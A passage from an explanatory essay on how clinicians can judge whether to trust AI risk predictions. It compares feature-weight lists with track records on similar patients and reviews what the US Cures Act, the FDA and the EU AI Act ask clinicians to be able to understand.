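$$\frac{0.80}{0.20}\times\frac{0.90}{0.85} = 4.24,$$

which is a probability of 81%. The list has added one percentage point. If the doctor comes away feeling almost certain, the rest of that feeling is false reassurance.

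Two recent experiments, neither on clinical decisions, show that people draw comfort from explanatory material without evaluating it. In *“Trust Junk” Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), information that revealed nothing about a discriminatory model's workings or possible biases still made participants agree with the model and trust it more. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that users valued explanations and looked at them, but accepted about as much advice as they did without them and were no more confident. The paper interprets the explanation as a "reassurance cue" rather than evidence to weigh.

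Some of Ghassemi and colleagues' objections depend on the model. An explanation may misdescribe a neural network's computation, which cannot happen with the complete contributions of a logistic regression. Even with the simplest model, though, clinicians can know which inputs mattered without knowing whether the prediction is right.

A local list also gives the doctor a chance to notice a fault in one patient's data that validation cannot find, such as the systolic blood pressure of 15 in Zhang's example. This is a strong argument for showing the values, though software could catch most such errors more reliably by checking every input against a plausible range.

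A third reply is that doctors answer for their decisions, so it seems unfair to hold them to account for advice they cannot question. The physicians in *It's still 100% on me* (2026), a study of AI tools and legal liability, wanted material to help them explain a decision to patients, such as a diagram of the patient's trend beside the recommendation. They also wanted to be able to consult a colleague and record what they had agreed. A weight list gives a doctor something to discuss, but the plotted results are more useful for either purpose.

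Researchers can also measure whether a list separates right predictions from wrong ones. Syed and colleagues did this using the direction of the largest SHAP value. In one of their datasets, predictions were wrong more often when this value pointed away from the prediction, but such predictions are often close calls, which the predicted probability already shows. A developer who wants to present a list as a reason to trust individual predictions should test whether it adds information beyond the predicted probability.

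On the present evidence, Ghassemi and colleagues are right about the use that matters most at the bedside, which is deciding whether to believe the score. A plausible list is little reason to believe it, though a list can help a doctor find a wrong input or explain a score to a patient.

### Showing how the model did on similar patients

To decide whether to trust a prediction, a doctor could instead look at how often the model was right about similar patients. *Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which each of 272 participants saw an AI's performance presented in one of five ways. Participants made better decisions when they saw how the AI had done on earlier cases similar to the current one, especially when it was confident but wrong. Stating its overall accuracy did not improve decisions. Participants who made better decisions did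 not report understanding the system any better.

All five displays conveyed performance, so the experiment cannot compare a track record with a weight list. The nearest comparison is in a review of medical imaging, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, which found mixed results for explanations that attribute a prediction to parts of the input. Results were most consistently positive for explanations that use examples, including similar cases. But many of the experiments were small. Only 16 people took part in the one that showed readers similar cases before they decided and improved their accuracy.

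A model's overall performance can mislead a doctor about a particular patient, as the sepsis model of Sivaraman and colleagues shows. In records of 6,928 patients, following the model's recommendations was associated with better outcomes than the original doctors' decisions. But among patients with abnormal values in at least five organ systems or test groups, the estimate favored the doctors' decisions, and the model's drop in performance compared with other patients was statistically significant.

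To give a track record for a laboratory model, the software could find the 100 patients most similar to the current one among those the developers did not use to fit the model, then compare their average predicted risk with the number who had the outcome. Suppose the average prediction was 30% and 18 of the 100 developed the disease. The 95% confidence interval for the outcome rate runs from about 12% to 27%, so the model has probably been overestimating the risk for patients of this kind, which a weight list could not have shown.

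The method needs enough similar patients. With only 10, of whom 2 developed the disease, the interval would run from about 6% to 51%. Someone also has to decide which patients count as similar. If the definition includes the number of tests, the software will match patients whom doctors were equally worried about. Otherwise, it may match a frequently tested patient with people who had one routine check-up.

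Like weights, similar patients are not a guide to treatment. Sivaraman and colleagues' model finds the 100 most similar cases, groups them by the treatment they received and recommends the treatment with the lowest death rate. With twelve treatments, an even split would base each death rate on about eight patients. Doctors also chose each treatment for a reason, so a low death rate may reflect which patients received the treatment rather than how well it worked.

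A screen can show both the model's track record and the local list, which give doctors different information. If there is room for only one, the track record is the better choice for a doctor deciding whether to believe the prediction.

### What US and EU rules ask clinicians to be able to understand

In the US, the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device. One condition is that health professionals can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they do not have to rely primarily on it. In guidance on the exemption revised in January 2026, the FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software reaches its output, what data they developed it on and how it performed in validation. It also recommends showing relevant facts about the individual patient, including missing or unexpected inputs.

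A top-weight list covers only part of the first item. The 2016 renal list is too incomplete for a doctor to review even one prediction. A doctor could reproduce the calculation from the full set of numbers, but none will do so on a ward round, and the validation results would still be missing. A local list covers the patient's own facts better if it includes the values, their dates and a mark on every value the software filled in. Software that fails the exemption's conditions can still reach hospitals as an authorised device, as the Sepsis ImmunoScore did.

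The EU AI Act classes AI as high-risk if it is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, or a safety component of one. This covers much decision-support software. Providers must make such a system transparent enough for users to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must state its accuracy and known risks in the instructions. The people who oversee the system must be able to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias (the tendency to follow a machine uncritically), and override it. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* summarises this as a need to understand a tool's reliability and risk of bias.

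The Act does not require weights, SHAP values or any other particular method, and a weight list on its own would not meet these requirements. The list contains no information about reliability. A high rank for sex or age may suggest bias, but the example of the disease marker with different normal levels in men and women shows how easily that can mislead. Accuracy figures for the relevant groups of patients come much closer to what the Act requires.

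The Act gives patients a separate right to an explanation of certain decisions. This right covers listed uses, including emergency triage, but not systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices. Neither this provision nor EU data-protection law specifies what a meaningful explanation must contain.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applies its high-risk requirements to medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying this by up to a year, so a hospital buying such software should check which date is in force.

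Both sets of rules assume that a doctor who can inspect a model's advice will catch its errors. The physicians in Vinas and colleagues' experiments had enough outcomes to discover that the AI's labels were worthless, but most did not. The clinicians Mingels and Penders interviewed also reported little legal or organisational support for dealing with the errors they do find. A hospital therefore needs to test whether its doctors override the model when it is wrong, for example by giving them past cases in which the model failed, with and without the list.
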